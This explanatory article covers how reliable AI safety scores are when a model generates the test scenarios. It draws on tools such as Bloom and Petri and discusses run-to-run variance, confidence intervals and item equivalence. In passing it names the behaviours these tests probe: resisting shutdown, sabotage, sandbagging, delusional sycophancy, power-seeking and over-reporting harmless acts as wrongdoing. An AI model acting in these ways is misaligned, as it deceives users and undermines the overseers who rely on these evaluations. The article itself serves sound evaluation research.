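# How reliable are AI safety scores when the test items are generated on the fly?

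## How a model-generated safety test produces a score

An AI safety evaluation tests how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. An evaluator might check whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, or whether an agent with access to company email resists a planned shutdown. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of test situations in which the model showed the unwanted behaviour. Researchers used to write the situations by hand and test every model on the same list. Many now have a language model write them, often while the test is running.

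These scores can affect whether a model is released. Rosu and Wang (2026) write in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that leading developers increasingly rely on automated auditing before deployment. Anthropic has used one such tool, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

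The model under test is the target. The generator, a model together with its instructions, writes the test situations, which evaluators call items or scenarios. All the items from one run of the generator form a suite. A rollout is one complete play-through of an item with the target. A judge, usually also a language model, reads the transcript of each rollout and scores it. A second run of the generator produces different items, so part of any score is due to chance. Anyone who publishes a score from a model-written test therefore has to show that different suites are equally hard.

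### Why evaluators have models write the items

Once the questions in a fixed test are public, they can end up in the text developers use to train the next model. A good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models (models that have not yet had the training that makes them assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, with reference answers and, in one case, a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The drop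 was much smaller for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which lost 1.5 points.

All 20 benchmarks measure capability, so the experiment does not show that any safety set has leaked. But the same web crawlers can reach a public safety set, and certifying one as clean is hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a search that finds no contamination supports a conclusion only about that search method and the access it had, and that the next crawl may make the conclusion out of date.

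Tests can also become outdated when models improve so much that the tests no longer measure what their makers cared about. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building Bloom, its tool for generating evaluations. *SSP-Bench* (2026) observes that a prompt every model refuses does little to rank them. Petrova and Burden (2026) had this problem even with the new test set in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Scores on harmful content and on sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) were bunched near the top, and the researchers could not tell whether current models handle these situations well or the scenarios were too easy.

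Building an alignment test by hand is also laborious, because researchers have to set up environments, write test cases and program the scoring. Anthropic argues that a team able to test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that they conceived, refined and generated tests of four behaviours in a few days. For comparison, they list hand-built sets such as SHADE-Arena, which has 17 environments for testing covert sabotage.

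A model can also save that labour by writing scenarios before the test begins. Petrova and Burden assembled 904 scenarios from Bloom, Petri and their own writing, had people review all the machine-made ones, and then tested 24 models on the finished set. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, another set from 2026, has 1,072 scenarios, of which software expanded 960. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 and agreed on pass or fail for 147 of them. In both cases the generator's habits still shape the set, but every target gets the same scenarios, and critics can read them. Once published, though, such a set can leak or become outdated like any other.

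Writing items during the test keeps them new to the target model, and researchers can ask for harder ones as models improve. But researchers have less control over the test, because nobody reads the items before the target receives them. A generator without tight constraints can also drift outside the subject of the test, a risk that *SSP-Bench* also notes. The items can lose their novelty too. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's own output could enter future training data and make models better at recognising a test.

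### From a description to a percentage: Bloom

Bloom starts from a configuration file that describes one behaviour and sets options such as the models and conversation length. One behaviour Gupta and colleagues tested was delusional sycophancy, in which an AI validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Their configuration specified five-turn conversations and included two real examples of health-related sycophancy.

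In the first stage, called understanding, a model reads the description and examples and writes a longer account of what the behaviour looks like, why it matters and what happened in the examples. The later stages work from this account, so a misreading here could affect the whole suite.

In the next stage, ideation, the generator writes the scenarios (100 in the published tests). Each specifies a situation, a simulated user, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the setting, and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A scenario for delusional sycophancy might feature a user convinced of a telepathic bond with a pet.

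During rollout, the generator turns a scenario into a system prompt and an opening message. It then simulates the user, and any software tools the scenario calls for, until the conversation reaches its maximum length or the behaviour appears. The simulated user's second message depends on the target's first reply, so two targets given the same scenario have different conversations, and the same target may have a different conversation on a second attempt.

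In the judgment stage, a judge model uses the transcripts to score each rollout from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. It also scores secondary qualities such as realism. Another model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole suite. The headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at or above a threshold, here 7, so a rollout with a 6 counts the same as one with a 1. Bloom can also report the average score, which reflects that difference.

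Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 rollouts for each of 16 models and four behaviours. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic's summary of the results gives Claude Opus 4.5 a rate of 0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88%. No plausible quirk of sampling explains a gap that wide. Scores close together, or close to a limit, are harder to read. It also matters that a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote the scenarios, played the users and graded the transcripts, because more rollouts will not average out a bias that runs through all three jobs. (Whether its 7 would also be a person's 7 is a separate question.)

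### An auditor that can go back: Petri

Petri appeared in October 2025, two months before Bloom. Petri's generator is an auditor, a model that converses with the target and adapts to the replies. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, along with the release of version 3.0. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

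An audit begins with a short instruction in plain English. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor is instructed to play someone near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support irrational plans. The auditor plans the scenario, gives the target an ordinary system prompt, and sends an opening message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. The target replies, the auditor responds, and the exchange continues until the auditor ends it or it reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default. If the scenario needs tools, the auditor makes up their results.

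The auditor can also rewind the conversation. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point, leave out any mention of the savings account and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps the abandoned branch in memory. Rewinding is a good way to test whether a refusal is robust, but it also makes the score depend partly on how many approaches the auditor tried.

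At the end, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions and cites particular messages as evidence. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions. For the Nevada case, the documentation gives illustrative scores of 6 for unprompted sycophancy and 4 for concerning behaviour. Some dimensions measure problems with the audit itself, such as the auditor failing to carry out a valid scenario or the conversation getting stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before trusting the others.

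Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to explore what a model does, then Bloom to measure how often it does it. A discovery can be useful even if no one has measured how often the behavior occurs. In Petri's first trials, for example, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each worked through 181 instructions with every target, and three judges each scored the resulting 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Anthropic published the averages with 95% confidence intervals, but cautioned that their absolute level depends on how many of the instructions could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a mix it called "largely arbitrary". Adding 50 instructions about drug synthesis would probably raise the average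 for cooperation with misuse, even if no model changed. The averages can still be used to compare models on the same instructions, but they don't support a claim that a model misbehaves 6% of the time.

The current version of Bloom, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, uses Petri's auditor to run its conversations. Rewinding is off by default, and each conversation is limited to 15 turns.

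### What a "seed" fixes

The word "seed" has several meanings here. In programming, a random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and an ordinary simulation run twice from the same random seed makes the same "random" choices both times. In Bloom, the seed is the configuration file, which contains a description of the behaviour, example transcripts and the choice of models. "Seed configuration" is a less ambiguous name for it, and the current Bloom documentation also uses "seed" for each scenario that the generator writes from the configuration. In Petri, a seed or seed instruction is the short text that describes one scenario to the auditor, like the one about the manic episode.

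Two Bloom runs reported as using the same seed can still use different test items. The configuration fixes the request, but a language model normally samples its words from a range of likely ones, so the same request can yield a different scenario each time. The simulated user and the target then add further variation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts differ between runs of one configuration. They still call Bloom reproducible, by which they mean that suites from the same configuration measure the same underlying behaviour. Experiments are needed to show how much the score varies between such runs.

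An evaluator who wants to give every target identical items can have Bloom write exact prompts for single-turn tests and send them word for word. For longer conversations, the current version saves its scenarios as files before testing any target, so a researcher can read them, delete the bad ones and keep the rest as a frozen suite. The auditor still improvises the user's lines in these conversations, and a frozen suite can leak into training data if it becomes public.

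### Reading a score of 6%

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its elicitation rate for some harmful behaviour is below 10%. The evaluation team generates one suite of 100 scenarios and runs each once. The judge finds the behaviour in six. Does this result show that the model's rate is below 10%?

That depends first on what the 6% is supposed to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. It could be the rate across all the scenarios this generator would write from this configuration, or the rate in real conversations with customers. These rates may differ widely, because the generator writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour and most customers are not trying to provoke it. The first estimand is narrower and easier to defend, so we will assume the developer's limit refers to it.

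Reliability is how consistent the score would be if the team repeated the measurement. Validity is how well the score measures what the team says it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but not valid. Validity is harder to check here because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody generally knows a model's true rate of any behaviour. They tested it indirectly by using system prompts to give models ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and comparing Bloom's scores with and without the prompt. The scores separated the two versions for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, which on inspection the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. This is decent evidence that a Bloom score rises when a behaviour becomes more common, but it does not establish that a score of 6% matches the true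 rate.

Even a perfectly valid test would produce scores that vary by chance. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent rollouts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here, that is √(0.06 × 0.94/100), or about 2.4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the observed 6%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times and computed a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.3% to 10.7%, but it is unreliable for rates near zero. If none of the 100 rollouts failed, the range would have zero width, implying certainty that the behaviour never occurs. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of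 the observed 6%, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself, and runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%.

The 10% limit falls inside that interval, so the suite has not shown that the model meets it. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce six or fewer failures in about 12% of such suites. The top of the interval would have been below the limit only with four or fewer failures. With four, it would have been 9.8%.

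These calculations assume that the 100 scenarios are independent draws and that the judge makes no mistakes. Scenarios that resemble one another provide less information than independent ones would, and a different generator might have written harder scenarios from the same description of the behaviour.

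## How much the score changes when the same test is run again

If the team that got 6% repeats the whole test with the same seed configuration, generator, target and judge, the second score will probably differ. The generator writes new scenarios, the conversations take different paths, and the judge, which also samples its words, may give the same transcript a 6 one time and a 7 the next. Freezing the suite fixes only the scenarios, so the conversations and the judge's scores can still vary.

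An evaluator can also set a model's temperature, which controls how freely it samples, to 0, so that the model always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) it rates most likely. Even then, the output usually varies between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server may change the order depending on which requests it processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeated runs of coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

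### Why middling scenarios vary most

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Scenarios that consistently brought out the behaviour being tested, or consistently failed to, got similar scores every time. Scores varied most for scenarios with averages in the middle of the 1-to-10 scale, because small differences in the conversation could raise or lower the score. They found the same pattern when they compared five variants of each of ten base scenarios.

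Arithmetic explains much of this. Count a rollout as 1 if it reaches the threshold of 7 and as 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability of a 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is *p*. A 1 lies 1 − *p* from the mean and occurs with probability *p*. A 0 lies *p* from the mean and occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The variance is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

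That is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, about 0.05 when *p* is 95%, and zero at either end.

The raw scores have a similar limit. If a scenario's scores average *m*, their variance cannot exceed (*m* − 1)(10 − *m*). A scenario that averages 9.5 has a standard deviation of at most about 2.1, compared with 4.5 for one that averages 5.5. So scenarios that average near either end of the scale have to look fairly stable. Scenarios in the middle can also be stable, for example if every score is a 5 or a 6, so the instability Gupta and colleagues found there is evidence about the conversations themselves.

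The standard-error formula applied earlier to the 6% score uses the same *p*(1 − *p*). If the true rate is 30% and each suite has 100 independent rollouts, each from a newly written scenario, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, which statisticians call the binomial spread.

Rerunning a frozen suite should move the score less. If scenario *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* of bringing out the behaviour, then

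*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*.

The average on the right is the noise from rerunning the same scenarios, and the variance of *pᵢ* is the noise from the generator's random choice of scenarios. If 60 of 100 scenarios never elicit the behaviour, 20 always do and 20 do so half the time, the expected rate is 30%. Rerunning them gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, because only 20 of them can give a different result. Drawing 100 new scenarios from the same mixture gives 4.6 points, which includes both kinds of noise.

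In a capability test, Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between runs. For 500 newly drawn tasks at that success rate, the binomial standard deviation is 2.2 points, about twice as large.

### Is Bloom's variance low?

Gupta and colleagues call the variance of Bloom's elicitation rates "generally low" and point to the mostly small error bars in their main results. Each bar shows the standard deviation across the three 100-rollout suites for one model and one behaviour. Their post charts the bars without giving their values, but the average rates are enough to calculate how long the bars should be if the suites differ only by chance.

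Error bars have to be short when the rate is near zero, because the results have little room to vary. In Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0% for both delusional sycophancy and sabotage. Its rate is 10% for self-preservation, which gives a binomial spread of 3.0 points, and 43% for self-preferential bias (favouring itself when asked to judge), which gives 5.0. Short bars near zero are therefore weaker evidence that Bloom is consistent than short bars at middling rates.

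Three suites are too few for that test. If suite scores roughly follow a bell curve, one can calculate how far a standard deviation estimated from a few repeats may lie from the true one:

| Number of repeats | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

If three repeats give a rate of 30% with an error bar of 2 points, the true spread could be anywhere from 1 to nearly 13 points, which includes the 4.6 expected from binomial variation. Standard deviations estimated from three repeats also tend to be too low. About 63% of them fall below the true value, and 22% are less than half of it. A chart could therefore show many short error bars even if every suite varied by the full binomial amount.

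The typical spread could be estimated by pooling the 64 combinations of model and behaviour in Bloom's main results. Dividing each observed variance by its binomial value and averaging the ratios would estimate the spread to within roughly 15%, or somewhat less precisely because the rates near zero contribute little. Estimating the spread of a single test requires more repeats. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a recommendation from reinforcement-learning research to use at least 20 pilot runs when estimating variance. Her own example shows why a single run is risky. One configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a set of five tasks, mostly because of one task. When she ran each configuration three times, its advantage shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task vanished.

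Whether 4.6 points counts as low depends on the decision. It hardly matters when one model scores 0% and another 88%. For a developer with a 10% limit it matters a lot, because two scores from the same unchanged model could easily fall on opposite sides. Averaging three suites brings the standard error at a 30% rate down to 2.6 points. (Bloom's error bars show how much single suites differ, so they are wider than the uncertainty of the average.)

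The binomial figure is a point of comparison, and the actual variation between suites can be larger or smaller. Suites will differ more than independent draws would if the generator gives each one a common theme, and they may differ less if it deliberately spreads its scenarios over many situations.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues repeated three suites five times each. The suites covered delusional sycophancy, self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning (a model's written reasoning failing to match what it does). Self-preservation was the least stable, but this doesn't show that it is inherently hard to measure, because the researchers used a different evaluator model and target for each suite and also varied the length of the conversations. The self-preservation suite had GPT-5 as evaluator and Grok 4 as target. Gupta and colleagues attribute the instability to the longer conversations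 and to GPT-5's judging, which is less consistent than the Claude models' when scoring the same transcript repeatedly. The rate itself may also have contributed, since Grok 4 scored between 43% and 70% on all four behaviours in the main benchmark, close to the 50% at which *p*(1 − *p*) is largest.

### Refusals that flip

Using fixed prompts removes the variation that comes from the generator and the simulated user. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got responses with different labels across the 20 attempts.

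Some of these flips come from the middle label, partial compliance. When Larsen merged it with full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. When he merged it with refusal instead, the rate fell to 11.4%. The kind of request also mattered. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of these 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. Two safety suites with different mixes of topics could therefore differ a good deal in how repeatable they look.

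At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts still flipped across the five random seeds. Larsen found that Llama gave exactly the same response all five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge also caused some flips. It gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five responses were identical, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips came from the judge. For Llama, it did this for only one of the 643 prompts with identical responses.

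A single Llama response still usually matched the majority label of five responses, agreeing in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of a single response, because it is one of the five. Larsen did not test larger models, which may be more or less consistent.

A flip rate also depends heavily on how many times the researcher runs each prompt. If a prompt has probability *p* of getting a harmful response, the probability of seeing both harmful and harmless responses in *k* runs is 1 − *pᵏ* − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. When *p* is 10%, that is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 88% for 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared directly.

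The overall failure rate can stay nearly the same when a test is run again. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the small run and 7.54% in the large one, but the number of prompts that failed at least once roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. With Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate on this fixed list, but far too few to identify which prompts the model could fail.

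*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) goes further and argues that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk of failure. In its calibration runs, the estimated probability of failure rose from near zero as the number of samples grew. If the failure probability is constant, the expected share of failures is the same after three responses as after 300, so such a rise can happen in one experiment but isn't a general property of sampling. The chance of having seen at least one failure does keep rising with more samples.

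In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) reports that models with similar scores in a shallow test can have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. The shallow test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0, while the repeated sampling also used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, so the extra samples may not account for the whole difference. Broadwater also warns that repeated responses may not be fully independent, for instance because of temporary server conditions. Confidence intervals that assume independence would then be too narrow.

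### Agents with longer tasks

An agent that takes dozens of steps has more chances to act differently from one run to the next. The best measurements of this variation come from capability tests, which check whether the agent finished a programming job, so their numbers don't apply directly to safety scores.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of the same agent on 32 test points, each pairing a coding scenario with a simulated user who was either relaxed or rude. The agent passed the automatic checks all five times on 15 points, failed all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the overall quality index (0 to 100) had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

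The index can stay nearly the same between runs even when half the items are unstable. Gains on some points offset losses on others, so the pass rate should vary by about 6.3 percentage points between runs, an estimate based on the number of passes at each point. The pass rate is one of six equally weighted components of the index, so this variation should move the index by about one point.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared two runs of a web-development test with the same coding model at temperature 0. The first-attempt result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With a second model, it changed on 104 of 820 (12.7%). AgentLens's 50% is higher partly because it comes from five runs. Any two of those runs would differ on about 26% of points.

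Yang and colleagues attribute all the flips to noise. The runs differed only in the simulated user, who gave feedback after a failed first attempt, and they reason that this could not affect first attempts. But the test abandons a project once the agent has failed a task twice, so successful feedback lets the agent try later tasks that it would otherwise have missed. Some of the 11.5% may therefore come from the feedback. Projects with the feedback switched off allow a cleaner comparison, and the swings there could still be large. On one, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to 0%.

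Judging by the logs, the causes seem mundane, such as a server that was slow to start or a command that timed out. Bloom simulates its tools, so a target has no real server to wait for, but one early difference can still change every later step.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to make agents' scores more repeatable. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, single-run scores for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 never reduced the spread between runs. It also lowered one agent's score, from 31.4% of tasks solved at temperature 1 to 20.4% at 0. Safety scores may shift in the same way, so a test at temperature 0 may not reflect how the model behaves at the settings customers use.

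### Rerunning scenarios or writing new ones

The current version of Bloom, Meridian Labs' software, lets an evaluator separate the two kinds of noise. It keeps its saved scenarios unless the user asks for new ones. *Evaluation* describes a setting for running each saved scenario several times, in what it calls epochs. By default the software averages the scores. It can also keep the highest, which shows whether at least one run reached the threshold. A scenario that brings out the behaviour 10% of the time would do so in 41% of five-run sets.

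For estimating an elicitation rate, new scenarios are usually the better use of a fixed budget. With *n* scenarios run *k* times each, the variance of the rate is

(variance of *pᵢ* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*k*)/*n*.

More reruns shrink only the second term. In the hypothetical mixture of 60, 20 and 20, running 100 scenarios five times each gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while running 500 different scenarios once each gives 2.0 with the same number of rollouts. A smaller batch of reruns is still useful because it shows which scenarios can pass on one run and fail on another, and a person should read the transcripts from those scenarios.

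## Whether different generated items measure the same thing

New scenarios improve the estimate of a rate only if they test the same behaviour as the old ones. For example, in one item for delusional sycophancy, the user believes in a telepathic bond with a pet. In another, the user has stopped taking medication because a voice on the radio advised it. Both fit the description in the configuration file, but a target model might often affirm the first user's delusion and almost never the second's.

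Exam boards have had the same problem for decades because they keep needing new questions that give the same results as the old ones. Test theory, the statistical study of tests, has several definitions of equivalence, some much stricter than others.

### How alike the items need to be

Two items are strictly parallel if every test taker has the same chance of passing either one. In a safety test, that has to hold for every target model, including models the evaluator hasn't tried yet. Evaluators need items this similar when they draw conclusions from single scenarios. Suppose the old version of a model failed a scenario and the new version passed a fresh variant. That is evidence of an improvement only if the variant is as hard as the original.

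Items can also measure one trait at different levels of difficulty. Test theorists describe this with an item response model, which in its simplest form gives the chance of passing as

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. In a safety test, passing would mean behaving well, and *θ* would be the target's resistance to the unwanted behaviour. A target two units above an item's difficulty fails 12% of the time. It fails 27% of the time if the item is one unit harder, and 50% if it is two units harder. A more resistant target does better on all of these items, so they rank targets in the same order. But nobody can compare raw failure rates from an easy suite and a hard one without estimating the difficulties and adjusting for them. A developer who writes a harder suite every year and wants to know whether its models are improving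 needs to make that adjustment.

The weakest requirement is that the items be random draws from one defined population. They may differ in difficulty and even in subject, because the score estimates the average over the whole population. Two suites then differ only by sampling error. This is enough to support a claim that a model's rate is below 10% across the scenarios one generator would write from one configuration, or to compare two targets on separate suites if both suites come from the same population and the comparison allows for the sampling error in each.

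Defining the population of items is hard when a language model writes them. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) traces generated tests back to the 1960s, when Hively and colleagues wrote rules that described every item a test could contain. By contrast, the population for a Bloom configuration is whatever scenarios one version of one model would write in response to one set of prompts and settings. Nobody can list them all, or draw more once the provider withdraws that version of the model.

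### Exam questions from templates

Automatic item generation is older than today's language models. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) describes the usual method. An expert starts from a good question, marks the parts that can change and lists the values each part can take. A program then combines these values to produce new questions. The paper's example is a medical licensing question about hernias. Its template varies details such as the patient's age, gender, pain and examination findings.

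One template can produce hundreds or thousands of questions, which would be expensive to write by hand. Gierl and Lai cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per question. They also cite a claim that a 40-question adaptive exam (in which each question depends on the answers so far) needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions if it runs twice a year. At that price, a bank that size would cost $3 million to $5 million.

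Generated questions are called isomorphic if they have similar statistical properties, such as difficulty. Using the same template doesn't guarantee this. In a medical question, for example, changing the patient's age could make a different diagnosis plausible. To check, someone still has to try the questions on test takers or predict their difficulty with a statistical model. Questions can also be too similar. According to Gierl and Lai, many test developers dismiss the products of simple templates as "clones" or "Franken-items".

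Bejar and colleagues tested whether a program could generate questions during the exam. They used the quantitative section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and turned 147 of 408 existing questions into templates. One template asks whether the distance between two cities on a map is greater than a given length. The scale, units and real distance change, but the reasoning and the correct answer stay the same. Experienced staff wrote out sample questions from each template, and the team dropped templates whose questions seemed to vary a lot in difficulty.

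In the trial, 243 students took a 28-question test in which the program generated at least half of the questions. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier official GRE scores, as high as the correlation between two sittings of the official test. But the average score fell from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues think lower motivation explains part of the drop, along with regression to the mean (people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time).

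The correlation can't show whether the generated questions were harder, because it would be the same if every student had scored 25 points lower. This hardly matters for ranking students, but it matters a lot for a developer with a 10% limit, because a suite could rank every model correctly and still put some on the wrong side of the limit.

Bejar and colleagues also wrote three fixed tests from another 20 templates, each with different questions from the same templates. The difficulties of questions from the same template correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between tests. Only about 90 students took each test, so chance alone would have kept the correlations below 1 even if those questions were equally hard.

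In a simulation of the same exam, Bejar and colleagues found that scores became less precise but not biased when questions from one template differed in difficulty. Suppose a template produces questions with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 equally often. A test taker with an ability of 0 passes half of them, and one with an ability of 1 passes 65%. If every question had a difficulty of 0, the second test taker would pass 73%. The variation in difficulty narrows the gap between their scores, so it takes more questions to detect the difference in ability.

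The simulation showed no bias partly because its difficulties were scattered around the right average. If a template's questions all turn out easier than the original, every score will be too high, and adding questions from that template won't help. *Estimating ability from items isomorphs*, also based on simulations, concludes that generated copies can be workable, but only after someone has estimated the error that copying introduces.

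### Measuring the differences within an item family

Items made from the same template or base scenario form an item family. Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, give each family its own distribution of item properties. Considering only difficulty, an item *i* in family *f* has

*bᵢ* = *μ_f* + *εᵢ*,

where *μ_f* is the family's average difficulty and *εᵢ* is the item's random departure from it, with standard deviation *σ_f*. If *σ_f* is zero, the family's items are equally hard. The larger it is, the less a result on one item says about the others. Evaluators can therefore estimate how equivalent the items are without having to declare them equivalent or not.

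Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, summarise an item family by the probability of answering a randomly generated member correctly. The counterpart in a safety test would be a target's failure rate averaged over all variants of a base scenario.

In *Modeling rule-based item generation*, Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden build each family of items from a combination of design rules and assume that items within a family differ only in surface features. A safety evaluator could similarly specify what tools the target has and whether anyone is watching it, then let the generator choose the names and the setting.

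These statistical models are hard to apply to AI because they usually estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of many people. An evaluator may have only a dozen or two AI models to test, and several may come from the same developer. Unlike a student, though, an AI model can take the same item 50 times without remembering it. Repeated runs can show whether two items are equally hard for that model, but the evaluator has to test other models to find out whether the items are equally hard for them too.

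### Two sets of questions about power-seeking

Templates depend heavily on experts, and *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that the resulting questions may not be diverse enough. Language models can write items without a template. Perez and colleagues (2022) used them to generate 154 datasets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For simple datasets, they asked a model to write yes/no questions about a trait. More complex datasets took several stages of writing and filtering. For questions about risks from advanced AI, they showed the model a few examples, asked for more, and then asked separately which answer matched the behaviour.

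Crowdworkers who checked a sample of the generated questions rated them as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than they did for human-written datasets. But two sets of relevant, correctly labelled questions can give different scores if one set is harder or covers different topics.

In 2024, a group of researchers looked for such differences in the questions about advanced AI. This part of the collection had about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, and people had written roughly a third of them. The researchers gave the human-written and model-written questions to two models and compared the share of answers that matched the risky behaviour. On average, the shares differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25%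 of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Categories averaged about 1,500 questions, so chance in which questions were sampled can't explain a gap that large.

Some of the differences had little to do with power-seeking. The human-written questions always ended with a cue to answer, and the model-written ones never did. Some items contained no question, some appeared more than ten times, and a few of the model-written ones included a hint that revealed the power-seeking answer. The researchers also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. If one of the two power-seeking sets still had an inverted key when the researchers compared the sets, the real gap was 13 points instead of 63. The averages over 16 categories depend much less on that result.

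The two sets of power-seeking questions also covered different topics. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 99% accuracy using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The researchers then had a newer model write replacement questions. The average gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after they extracted the main topics from the human-written questions and told the model to cover them. So a good part of the gap probably came from differences in what the questions were about, even though both sets had the same name.

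Agreement with the human-written questions doesn't prove that a new set is good, because people also write poor questions. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rate quality out of 10, and the human-written questions averaged 7.2 while the original model-written ones averaged 8.1. These ratings are weak evidence, because a model may prefer text written by another model. Still, the researchers didn't treat the human-written questions as a standard, and they left the topic instructions out of their final datasets to allow more variety.

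An early Anthropic model from 2022 wrote the original questions, which mostly asked models what they would do and accepted a single letter as the answer. We can therefore infer little about current generators from the size of the gaps. But the mismatch in topics could still happen, and crowdworkers who check one question at a time would be unlikely to notice it.

### Variants from Bloom and from a rule-based program

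Newer tools make it easier to compare variants directly. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many scenarios in a suite are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten base scenarios and four altered versions of each. Gupta and colleagues compared variants using this setting and found the same pattern as in reruns of a single scenario.

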